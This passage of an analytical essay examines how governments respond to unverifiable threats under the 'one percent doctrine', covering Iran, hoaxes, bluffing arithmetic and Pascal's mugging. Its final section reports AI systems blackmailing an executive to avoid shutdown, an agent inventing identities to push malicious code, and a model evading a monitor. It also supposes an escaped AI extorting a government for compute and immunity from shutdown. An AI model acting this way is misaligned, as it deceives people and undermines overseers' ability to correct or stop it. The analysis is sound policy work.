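- In the written annual assessment, ODNI (2026), her office, judged that Iran "was intending to try to recover".

The written testimony and the annual assessment would be consistent if Iran intended to rebuild but had not started, though "trying to recover" suggests that it had. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) reported that when a senator asked Gabbard why she had left out the written passage, she said she had been short of time. None of the three versions supports the claim that Iran was two weeks from a weapon. As with Iraq, a president had described the threat as nearly certain.

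The fighting wound down in April, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum that was supposed to lead to nuclear talks. It soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes ships hitting mines there and an American blockade of Iranian ports. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) quotes Trump, who admitted that the war had raised costs for Americans, as saying he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer". Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that he announced on 1 December that the United States no longer wanted an agreement.

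Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In a 13 November report, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Diplomats suspected it was in the tunnel complex there (Murphy and Götz, 2026, *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan*). The agency believed the tunnels also held much of the highly enriched uranium, and satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance.

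### Whether force made an Iranian bomb less likely

Defenders of the 2025 strikes have a reasonable case. In 12 days Israel and the United States badly damaged an enrichment industry that had taken decades to build and was adding enough material for a bomb every month. If Gabbard's written testimony was right, Iran had not begun to restore it eight months later. Grossi said in June 2026 that most people thought the uranium was still where it had been before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran also chose to keep the inspectors out, although it had a legal duty to admit them.

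The second war makes it harder to argue that the harm was tolerable. If the first strikes had removed the danger, the nuclear case for the second war was weak. If they had not, trying to remove it has involved two wars and disrupted the oil trade, and Iran still has the uranium as far as anyone knows.

Critics argue that the attacks also gave Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. The chance that Iran gets one is the chance that it decides to build one multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds. Suppose that without an attack there is a 25% chance that Iran decides to build a bomb and an 80% chance that it succeeds if it tries, which makes the overall chance 20%. If bombing halves the chance of success to 40% but doubles the chance that Iran decides to build a bomb to 50%, the overall chance is still 20%. If the chance that Iran decides to build one rises only to 30%, the overall chance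 falls to 12%.

Earlier attacks don't help much in judging which is more likely. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam began a larger, secret weapons programme, and Braut-Hegghammer concluded in a 2011 study that the attack had encouraged him. Syria, as far as anyone knows, never built another reactor. But Syria had depended on North Korean help, whereas Iran makes its own centrifuges and has many trained engineers, so in this respect Iran looks more like Iraq.

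Inspectors with access to the tunnels could quickly settle some of these disagreements by counting the uranium and seeing what remained of the plants. Those inspections would not show whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb, although captured records or defectors might one day reveal it, as they did in Iraq. The argument over the 2025 strikes is mostly about whether Iran would have built one if nobody had attacked, which no inspection can establish.

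Iran told the agency in the autumn of 2026 that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while Trump was threatening further attacks. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. This is a serious problem for the one percent doctrine because, without inspections, nobody can bring the estimated chance of an Iranian bomb below 1%, so the doctrine always calls for another attack. That threat gives Iran a reason to keep the inspectors out.

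## What the cases share and what a bluffer gains from each rule

In most of these cases, the warning came from someone other than the supposed attacker, often someone who stood to gain if officials believed it.

| Case | Who made the claim | Who gained from alarm | What officials could check | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's nuclear help, 2001 | CIA sources, and bin Laden in an interview | Al-Qaeda, if the boast deterred anyone | The scientists, once Pakistan held them | Arrests, frozen accounts | No bomb, but a real anthrax laboratory |
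| Dragonfire, 2001 | One informant | Unknown | Likely hiding places | Secret search | No bomb found |
| Smallpox, 2002–03 | American analysts | Possibly supporters of war | Very little | Vaccination of volunteers and troops | No attack |
| Iraq, 2003 | American and British governments, defectors | Curveball, and officials who wanted Saddam gone | Any site that inspectors could enter | Invasion | No weapons |
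| Cancelled flights, 2003 | A contractor | The contractor | The broadcasts | Almost 30 cancellations | No hidden codes |
| Nuclear letters, since 1970 | The threatener | The threatener, if paid | The message and any sample | Assessment, a few searches | No bombs |
| Anthrax letters, 1998–2001 | The threatener | Hoaxers who wanted a scare | The powder | Decontamination, later mostly tests | Hoaxes, then five deaths |
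| Syria, 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence | Israel, which wanted American help | The building, but not its purpose | Israeli air strike | A reactor |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Israeli and American leaders | Those who already favoured a strike | Declared plants, until the bombing | Two bombing campaigns | Damaged plants, uranium unaccounted for |

These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember invasions and scandals and forget the warnings that officials checked and dropped. The nuclear letters come closest to a full count.

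A motive for raising the alarm is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Israel wanted American help against Syria and supplied genuine photographs, while Curveball wanted to bring Saddam down and made up his story. American analysts could check the photographs but not the story. When officials could examine an object, such as a powder, a television picture or a stock of uranium, they could usually get an answer within days or weeks, but they never had a comparable test for a ruler's intentions.

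### Extortion, provocation and diversion

If a government acts on threats that have only a small chance of being real, other people can make it act by convincing it that a threat has such a chance. What they gain depends on what the government does.

In extortion, the bluffer wants a concession, such as money, a prisoner release or a policy change. The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argue in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that concessions invite further demands. They write that Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in May 2000 persuaded the Palestinian group Hamas that Israel's resolve was weakening, and encouraged it to start an uprising that September. They also cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that governments made substantial concessions soon after half of the suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003.

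Abrahms (2011), by contrast, reviews studies from several disciplines and concludes that terrorism does not promote concessions. Target countries tend to become less willing to compromise, especially as the violence gets worse. Both sides are discussing groups that had already killed people, so their evidence applies only indirectly to a bluffer who has only a letter. If Abrahms is right about those groups, though, a bluffer should expect even less success.

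Cheney's doctrine called for force, which is a good response to extortion if the government can find the extortionist and he wants to avoid a raid. A man who demands $200,000 and is raided instead ends up worse off, particularly if he has no bomb.

A bluffer who uses provocation wants the government to attack, either because the attack will win him support or because it will fall on someone he hates. Kydd and Walter describe the first kind as an attempt to draw the enemy into indiscriminate violence that radicalises the population, and they think this was probably part of al-Qaeda's aim on 11 September. That provocation took 19 hijackers and years of planning, but a convincing rumour might be enough to provoke a government that follows the doctrine.

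A bluffer is safer provoking an attack on a third party than on itself. Curveball is the clearest example. He had no weapon and made no threat, but he helped persuade a government that his enemy had one, and that government removed his enemy. Many officials wanted the war anyway, but a rival state or an exile group could deliberately do what he did, and at a threshold of 1% its story would not need to be very convincing.

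Provoking an attack on oneself is riskier. Al-Qaeda lost its Afghan refuge within months of September 11, and the Taliban lost power for twenty years. So force probably deters provocateurs who hold territory, but does little to deter a small group that can scatter or an informant living in another country.

In diversion, the bluffer wants to use up the government's money and attention. He needs no demand or victim. In a 2004 broadcast, bin Laden said that al-Qaeda would make America "bleed to the point of bankruptcy". He also boasted that he only had to send two fighters to the far east with a cloth marked "al-Qaeda" to make American generals race there. He was exaggerating, but threats did divert attention in some of these cases. Most local health agencies reported that smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism, and powder hoaxes strained the police while a real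 anthrax attacker was at large.

The doctrine is especially vulnerable to diversion because officials must assign as many staff to a threat with a one percent chance of being real as they would to a confirmed one. If an agency has 100 analysts and would assign ten to a confirmed threat, ten bluffs will occupy the whole agency.

### How many bluffs a threshold allows

It is possible to work out how many bluffs a threshold rule will tolerate. Suppose a government responds whenever the probability that a claim is real is at least t. It receives R real threats and B bluffs and cannot tell them apart. The probability that any one of them is real is R ÷ (R + B), so the government responds as long as

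R ÷ (R + B) ≥ t.

Rearranging this gives the largest number of bluffs per real threat that will still get a response:

B ÷ R ≤ (1 − t) ÷ t.

At a threshold of 50%, the government will act on up to one bluff for each real threat. At 10% it will act on up to nine, and at 1% up to 99. The same arithmetic applies in Debs and Monteiro's model of war, so a break-even probability of 10% meant that nine in every ten attacks were mistaken.

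The formula gives the maximum number of bluffs per real threat at which the government will still respond, and the number will rise towards that maximum when bluffing is easy and carries little risk. Suppose the threshold is 1% and 20 bluffs arrive for each real threat. Every bluffer gets what he wants, so other people have a reason to try. If 150 arrive, the probability that a given threat is real falls to about 0.7%, the government stops responding, and bluffing stops working. Some bluffers then give up, the probability recovers, and the government responds again. If enough people are willing to bluff and can see how the government behaves, the number should settle near 99.

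While the government is ignoring every threat, it also ignores the real one, so a flood of bluffs can cause a false negative as well as many false positives.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) reaches the same ratio from a different starting point. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor may choose how to investigate but must report the result honestly. If he investigates perfectly, the judge convicts 30 people. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and three-sevenths of the innocent, which is another 30 people. The judge then convicts all 60, even though she knows how he designed the investigation, because each of them is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

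The judge's threshold is 50%, and she convicts one innocent person for each guilty one, as the formula predicts. If her threshold were 1% and only one defendant in 1,000 were guilty, the prosecutor could get her to convict 99 innocent people for each guilty one. A contractor who designs his own test for terrorist messages is much like the prosecutor, except that nobody forces him to report honestly. If officials allow for the possibility that he is lying, lying does not help him beat the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on how they interpret his reports.

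A 1% threshold protects a government from repeated bluffs only if it keeps count of them and lowers its estimates accordingly. An official who judges each letter on its own, and feels that 1% is the lowest figure he can honestly give to anything possible, will respond to every letter. Americans had sent some 350 nuclear threats by 2012, and none involved a bomb. That is already well past the 99 bluffs for each real threat that a 1% estimate implies.

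Bluffers can also exploit the expected-loss rule, though less so when the response is expensive. In the earlier example, the 500-billion-dollar military operation broke even at a probability of 10%. If bluffers push the probability down to exactly 10%, the government carries out ten operations for each real threat. These cost 5 trillion dollars and save 5 trillion, so the bluffers have eliminated the net benefit of responding. The doctrine, as calculated earlier, would cost ten times as much for the same saving.

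A government could do better by deciding in advance to respond only to threats with a probability above 20%. Bluffers could then trigger at most four false responses for each real one, and the five operations would cost 2.5 trillion dollars and save 5 trillion. But this policy is hard to keep, because responding to a single threat with a probability of 15% is still worth the money, and an official who doesn't respond may be ignoring a real threat.

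### Penalties and costly evidence

Bluffing is worthwhile if

chance of a response × prize > cost of bluffing + chance of capture × penalty.

The Boston extortionist demanded $200,000 in 1974. If the government always pays such a demand and catches one bluffer in five, only a penalty that a bluffer minds more than losing $1 million will deter him. If it pays one time in ten, his average prize falls to $20,000, and a penalty he minds as much as losing $100,000 is enough. Refusing more often and punishing more heavily therefore reinforce each other.

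Penalties work best against people such as the Wilmington employee, who lived within reach of the FBI. They work badly against anyone who expects to die. They work only slightly better against sellers and informants, because it is hard to prove that a false warning was a lie. Montgomery, for example, never went to prison. A government that punished every mistaken informant would also deter informants who were right.

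The alternative is to demand evidence that bluffers won't provide. Kydd and Walter call an action a costly signal if it is so costly that bluffers and liars won't take it, in contrast to cheap talk, which anyone can produce. In 1965, North Vietnam would have liked to persuade the United States that it was determined to fight, but any government would have said so, so North Vietnam had to fight a long war to prove it.

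A good test makes the ceiling on bluffs very hard to reach, though it doesn't lower it. Suppose that everyone with a real weapon can send a sample and that only one bluffer in a thousand can fake one. If the government ignores claims that come without a sample, a 1% threshold still has it acting on up to 99 bluffs per real threat, but 99,000 people have to bluff for 99 to get through.

A government that demands evidence will reject some real threats, because some people with a real weapon can't send a sample safely or don't want to help investigators by sending one. It also gives people with real weapons a reason to attack, since an attack is usually the most convincing evidence of a weapon. As Kydd and Walter point out, if al-Qaeda had warned on 10 September 2001 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, the warning would have had far less effect than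 the attacks did.

Intelligence can reduce both kinds of error without requiring anything from the threatener. In *Terrorist Signalling and the Value of Intelligence*, Arce and Sandler (2007) model a government that doesn't know which of two types of group it faces. The government may concede to a group that would not have attacked, or refuse to concede to one that then attacks on a larger scale. They measure the value of intelligence by the regret it would avoid.

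In a simplified example with invented numbers, a government receives 100 claims, one of which is real. Conceding costs 1 billion dollars each time, and the real attack would cost 60 billion. Conceding to everyone costs 100 billion and refusing everyone costs 60 billion, so without further information the government should refuse. If it knew which claim was real, it would concede once and pay 1 billion. Perfect intelligence would therefore save 59 billion dollars, or 590 million per claim. Even a much less reliable check would be worth a great deal, and most of the checks in these cases were cheap, such as the few engineers the French needed to discredit Montgomery's bar codes.

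### Pascal's mugging

All this assumes that the government knows how large the loss would be. Often its only figure comes from the threatener, who can choose any number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, described the extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger says that unless he gets five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

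The stranger is almost certainly lying. But when probabilities are multiplied by lives, ordinary disbelief is not strong enough to offset a number as large as 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky had in mind a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He was sure he would not hand over the five dollars, but he could not say which rule justified refusing, and he worried about an AI that did the calculation literally.

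The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness made it sensible to believe in God. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. He first tries to rob Pascal, who can see that he has forgotten his gun. He then claims to have magic powers, which Pascal cannot check. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

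Claims of magic wouldn't fool a government, but a threatener can use the same trick with ordinary numbers. Suppose a response costs 1 billion dollars and removes the whole risk, and officials value a life at 10 million dollars. A bluffer who adds zeros to the claimed death toll lowers the break-even probability and raises the number of bluffs the government will tolerate.

| Claimed deaths | Claimed loss | Break-even probability | Bluffs per real threat |
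|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 10% | 9 |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 1 billion | $10 quadrillion | 0.00001% | 9,999,999 |

The one percent doctrine does better than the expected-loss rule here. An official who thinks a claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being true can ignore it under the doctrine, however many deaths the threatener mentions.

Dismissing Cheney's worry as a Pascal's mugging is a mistake. The blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use the phrase for any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes. A 1% chance is a hundred trillion times as large as the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise, and sensible people buy insurance against less likely things.

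One reply to the mugger is that paying him might be as dangerous as refusing, since he might kill the people anyway, or kill them because Pascal paid. The same worry is reasonable with a terrorist, who might spend a ransom on the weapon he was pretending to have. But the reply works only if the two risks are almost exactly equal, because with stakes this large even a small difference determines whether Pascal should pay. People carry out their threats and promises somewhat more often than they do the opposite, so some difference probably remains.

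### Doubting larger claims more

In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives the most natural answer before the mugger mentions magic. He thinks there might be one chance in a thousand that the man would bring him 100 livres, but a much smaller chance that he would bring 20,000. Baumann (2009) builds on this in *Counting on numbers*, arguing that the probability should fall as the promised sum rises. If doubling the sum at least halves the probability, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

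The post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the probability that the mugger can deliver may depend on his means and not on the amount he promises. If he has magic, he can produce a quadrillion happy days as easily as ten. Contagious disease works in a similar way, since someone who can infect a thousand people with a germ that spreads may be able to infect a million with hardly any more work. Killing more people with a bomb or a chemical takes more material, so Baumann's reply is much stronger for those threats.

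The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason for the probability to fall, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls the leverage penalty. Very few people can ever be in a position to make a decision on which a billion lives depend, so anyone who seems to be in that position should doubt that they are. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might also apply to claims that are probable enough to act on. Hanson's argument is harder to apply to heads of government, since some of them do make decisions on which millions of lives depend.

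The drawback of this answer is that officials would be slowest to believe in the worst weapons. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a single bomb of a new type might destroy a whole port. No bomb at the time could do that, and an official who cut the probability in proportion to the claimed damage might have put the letter aside. Einstein could point to recent experiments with uranium, so the sensible course was to start sceptical and become less so in light of the physics. That works if the initial cut in probability is small enough for real evidence to outweigh it.

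### Ignoring tiny probabilities or capping the loss

Another answer is to treat every probability below some level as zero. One commenter on the epistemic-problem post defends this on practical grounds, arguing that if Pascal pays everyone who makes such an offer, he will almost certainly run out of money long before he meets an honest wizard. The average payoff is a poor guide for someone who can't afford to play enough times to get close to it.

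*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled way to set the level below which a risk can be ignored, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. Such a level also makes decisions depend on how officials divide up the risks. Suppose a government ignores anything below one in 1,000 and faces 1,000 independent threats, each with one chance in 10,000 of being real. It ignores them all, although there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one is real. If it counted them as one threat, it would act. The rule works worst for cheap precautions. A small search for a nuclear bomb could be worth making even if the chance that the threat was real were one in a million, but a government that ignored everything below one in 100,000 would not make it.

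The problem also remains when magic is ruled out. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants only a free pint. He doesn't appeal to another dimension, but argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance of an everyday action affecting it.

A government can also cap the loss it counts from any attack. With a cap of 10 trillion dollars, a bluffer gains nothing by raising his claim from a million deaths to a billion. But if a response costs 1 billion dollars, the break-even probability is still 0.01%, so the government will still respond to up to 9,999 bluffs for each real threat. A cap of 100 billion dollars would reduce this to 99 bluffs, but an attack that killed 10,000 people would then count as much as one that killed everybody.

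A commenter on the epistemic-problem post found a similar problem with a related idea, a cap on probability times stakes. A cap worth 20 happy years would let muggers take nearly everything a person has, while a much lower one would give that person little reason to save for retirement. The number of people alive also sets a natural limit, but eight billion lives at 10 million dollars each come to 80 quadrillion dollars, too high a limit to stop much bluffing.

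### A commitment to refuse

Unlike the answers so far, which concern what the government believes, a commitment to refuse changes the bluffer's incentives. If everyone knows that a government will never pay, nobody can profit from threatening it, whether the threat is real or false. The epistemic-problem post argues that this works against Yudkowsky's mugger if his victim ignores all blackmail and accepts only bargains that benefit both sides. It does not work against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a bargain. Montgomery was like Bostrom's mugger. He threatened no one and sold the government what looked like protection against a terrible loss.

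Governments have long pledged not to negotiate with terrorists. According to *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), the logic of this pledge is sound only if terrorists gain only from having their demands met and both sides know everything relevant. Hostage-taking continued, and even the firmest governments broke the pledge. President Ronald Reagan's administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom Palestinian gunmen seized at Maalot in May 1974. Israeli troops eventually stormed the school, and more than 20 of the children died.

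Refusing a demand is extremely hard once the threat is real and the victims are identifiable, and threateners know this. They may therefore test a government's pledge to refuse, and the government then suffers the consequences of refusing without having deterred the threat. It can make the pledge more credible by passing a law or by taking the decision away from the people under most pressure. But the harder a pledge is to break, the more likely the government is to keep it even when breaking it would save a city.

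Suppose a government can prevent a threatened attack with a concession that costs 1 billion dollars, but conceding attracts 99 bluffs for every real threat. If it concedes every time, it pays 100 billion dollars per real threat. If it commits to refusing, the bluffs stop, but some real threats may be carried out. When an attack would cost 200 billion dollars, refusing is cheaper if fewer than half of real threats are carried out. When an attack would cost 10 trillion, that share must be below 1%.

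These figures leave out the people who would build a weapon only because extortion was profitable, and refusing to pay would stop some of them. Even so, a policy of refusal that makes sense for kidnappings is much riskier when one failure could destroy a city. Nobody knows how often someone with a real nuclear or biological weapon would use it after a refusal, because no government has publicly faced that choice.

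In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of what a choice is worth. The two consider how far this would help him plan to avoid future muggings. Officials have the same reason to plan early. An estimate of one in a million, made in an hour on the telephone with a threatener, may easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and the threatener is trying to push it upwards.

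A government that will never pay can still respond to the threat by searching for the bomb, tracing the letter and warning hospitals. In 1975, the FBI left a fake ransom for the New York extortionist. A bluffer who wants to divert resources gains more from a larger response, so a quiet search by a few people gives him little.

To guard against provocation, a government would instead commit to not attacking on the basis of a claim that nobody has checked. Under this rule, Curveball's claims alone could not have helped to start a war. The drawback is again that the government may fail to act on a real threat. If the only witness to a weapon is telling the truth but his story can't be checked in time, the government will leave the weapon in place.

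## An AI that claims to have a biological weapon

There are no public reports of an AI system threatening to release a biological weapon. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is also no public evidence that an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps by itself) has started a weapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen. The following case is hypothetical.

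Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's control and is running on computers that nobody has found. It writes to a government that it has a contagious pathogen, and that an accomplice will release the pathogen unless the government supplies a large amount of computing power and promises never to shut the system down. Officials cannot find out in time whether the pathogen exists, or even be sure that an AI sent the message.

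### Whether an AI could have the weapon

A computer program cannot handle a test tube, so it would need a willing accomplice, people it had tricked or hired, or automated laboratory equipment. Most of the research is about how much an AI can help an untrained person, which is relevant to the first two routes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons. Anthropic (2026) treats its recent models as past the lower threshold, although it says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model is, and it has concluded that none has reached the higher one. Experts who tested Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented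 the scientific literature and made errors that users without expertise did not notice.

The company treats a model as dangerous without being sure, so it filters dangerous requests and, for its strongest models, restricts some kinds of biology research. This resembles Cheney's rule, but the burden on honest scientists is small enough that the expected-loss rule might well justify these measures too.

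The largest test in a real laboratory gave a less alarming result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

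The AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real plotter would have to find. But the models they tested are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

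Sceptics think the physical work of making and using a biological weapon will remain the obstacle. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, accepts that an unrestricted AI could help someone to handle, grow and store a germ. He doubts that it could help much with obtaining the right strain or dispersing it effectively, and complains that warnings about AI usually leave these steps out. In *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, the virologist Gustavo Palacios compares a virus to a Swiss watch and asks whether an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites a 2025 finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that turning an AI's knowledge into a weapon would still take specialised expertise and laboratory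 work.

Mauroni's point about dispersal is weaker for a contagious disease, which people spread to one another. Palacios himself worries about experienced people using AI. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) agree with the sceptics that AI currently helps mainly with digital work, but they cite an argument that experts overstate the importance of hands-on skill. In one study they describe, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. They also describe robotic systems that can already carry out some routine laboratory procedures. But no published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that worked when someone made it.

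On this evidence, an AI that could enlist only untrained helpers would very probably be bluffing. Its claim would be harder to dismiss if it had recruited an experienced virologist, though the virologist would then matter more to the plot than the AI.

### Blackmail and false identities

An AI that cannot make a weapon might still be able to make a threat. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on 16 models from several developers. In one experiment, a model managing email at an invented company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's leading models, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80% or more.

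The experimenters had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Some models may also have suspected that the situation was staged, but that is little comfort, because Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that it was probably in a test. The model really did have the emails, so it was not bluffing.

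In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI agent had used deception against real people. The institute had set several models a hacking challenge 122 times and deliberately given them access to the internet. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), agents went beyond the challenge in ten of these runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people involved, invented several identities and used them to press the volunteer who maintained the project to approve the code. When someone objected, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it.

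ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that models from two leading companies adopted false identities without being told to deceive anyone. The institute that tested them had switched off the developers' usual filters against hacking and stressed that the public does not get the models in this form. It found no resulting harm. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed cases in which their own models broke out of their constraints during hacking tests.

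In August 2026, partly because of such incidents, Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways. Its newer results are mixed. When Anthropic tempted Claude Opus 5.5 to cross the boundaries of its computer environment, the model tried in only 1.5% of cases, none of them serious. In another test, Opus 5.5 had to carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor noticing. It almost always failed if the monitor could read its reasoning, but it succeeded 49% of the time in one version of the test where the monitor could not.

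These findings make it more plausible that a threatening message really came from an AI, but not that the AI has a pathogen. If anything, they are a reason to trust its claim less, since a system that will invent people to get code approved might also falsely claim to have a weapon.

### From 0.1% to 1.1%

If officials start with a 0.1% chance that the claim is true, then out of 100,000 such messages, 100 would be real and 99,900 would be bluffs. Nobody has measured this probability, and the figure only illustrates how evidence should change it.

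Now the analysts find something in the message that 99% of senders with a real pathogen would include, but only 9% of bluffers would. A capable sender is thus 11 times as likely as a bluffer to include it. Of the 100,000 messages, 99 real ones and 8,991 bluffs would contain it, so the chance that this one is real rises to 99 ÷ 9,090, or about 1.1%.

A shorter way to get the same result is to multiply the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 11, which gives 11 to 999, or about 1.1%.

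| How many times likelier the evidence is from a capable sender | Probability that the claim is true | One percent doctrine | A 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | No instruction | No response |
| 10 | 0.99% | No instruction | No response |
| 11 | 1.09% | Full response | No response |
| 111 | 10% | Full response | Full response |
| 999 | 50% | Full response | Full response |

Under the doctrine, the government doesn't have to respond if the evidence is ten times likelier when the AI has the weapon than when it is bluffing, but must respond fully if the evidence is 11 times likelier. No analyst can measure evidence that finely. A 10% threshold also creates a sudden jump, but the evidence must be about 111 times likelier to reach it, and a bluffing AI would find such evidence much harder to produce.

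Published estimates of a related risk show how much can depend on this jump. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a human attacker acting alone, or nearly alone, starts an epidemic at 0.15% without much help from AI, and at 1.0% if AI systems learn to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates, and their typical answer for the second case was 0.6%. An official applying the doctrine would respond in full to Righetti's 1.0% but have no instruction to respond to the reviewers' 0.6%, although both figures fall within Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13%.

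Details that a bluffer can copy should barely change the estimate. A 14-year-old in Orlando could draw a passable nuclear bomb, and an AI can do much better. In one study covered by The Star, ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work, so a fluent, accurate letter about viruses is now little evidence about the sender. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told the newspaper that there is an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act. She was defending her company's product, but the point also applies to threats, since a sender who can write a plausible threat may not be able to carry it out.

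If 95% of capable senders and 90% of bluffers would get some technical detail right, getting it right raises the probability that the sender is capable only from 0.1% to about 0.106%. Ten separate details like this raise it to about 0.17%. An analyst who overrates the details, treating each as twice as likely to come from a capable sender as from a bluffer, will reach 51% after ten. An AI can add ten or a hundred details with almost no effort.

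A sample that an independent laboratory confirmed would deserve far more weight, like the vial from Wilmington. But even a genuine sample would not show whether an AI sent it, how much more there is, or whether anyone is ready to release it.

### Why an AI can bluff more cheaply

A human extortionist must compose each letter and risks leaving a fingerprint or a return address. An AI could send thousands of different threats to officials, companies and newspapers, then develop whichever one worked. Repeated attempts weaken even good evidence. If a bluffer has a 9% chance of producing the telltale feature in one attempt, it has a 61% chance of producing it at least once in ten. Analysts who see only the best of ten attempts should therefore treat the feature as about 1.6 times likelier to come from a capable sender, rather than 11 times. The probability that the sender is capable then rises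 only from 0.1% to 0.16%.

The AI could also invent witnesses to support its claim. If an independent witness's story is 11 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, it raises the probability of the claim from 0.1% to 1.1%. A second such witness raises it to about 11%, and a third to 57%. But if the AI invented all three, as the agent in the British test invented its supporters, they count as one source at most. Investigators would have to meet the witnesses in person, or at least establish that they existed before the threat.

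*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper by three researchers connected with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that a rogue AI would be a new class of adversary and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". A government can threaten to punish it by deleting it, but a system that expects deletion anyway has nothing more to lose, and one with hidden copies may lose little. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the prospect of being shut down helped provoke the coercion. Some systems might be easier to deter, since one that wanted to keep running might accept limits in return for a better chance of doing so.

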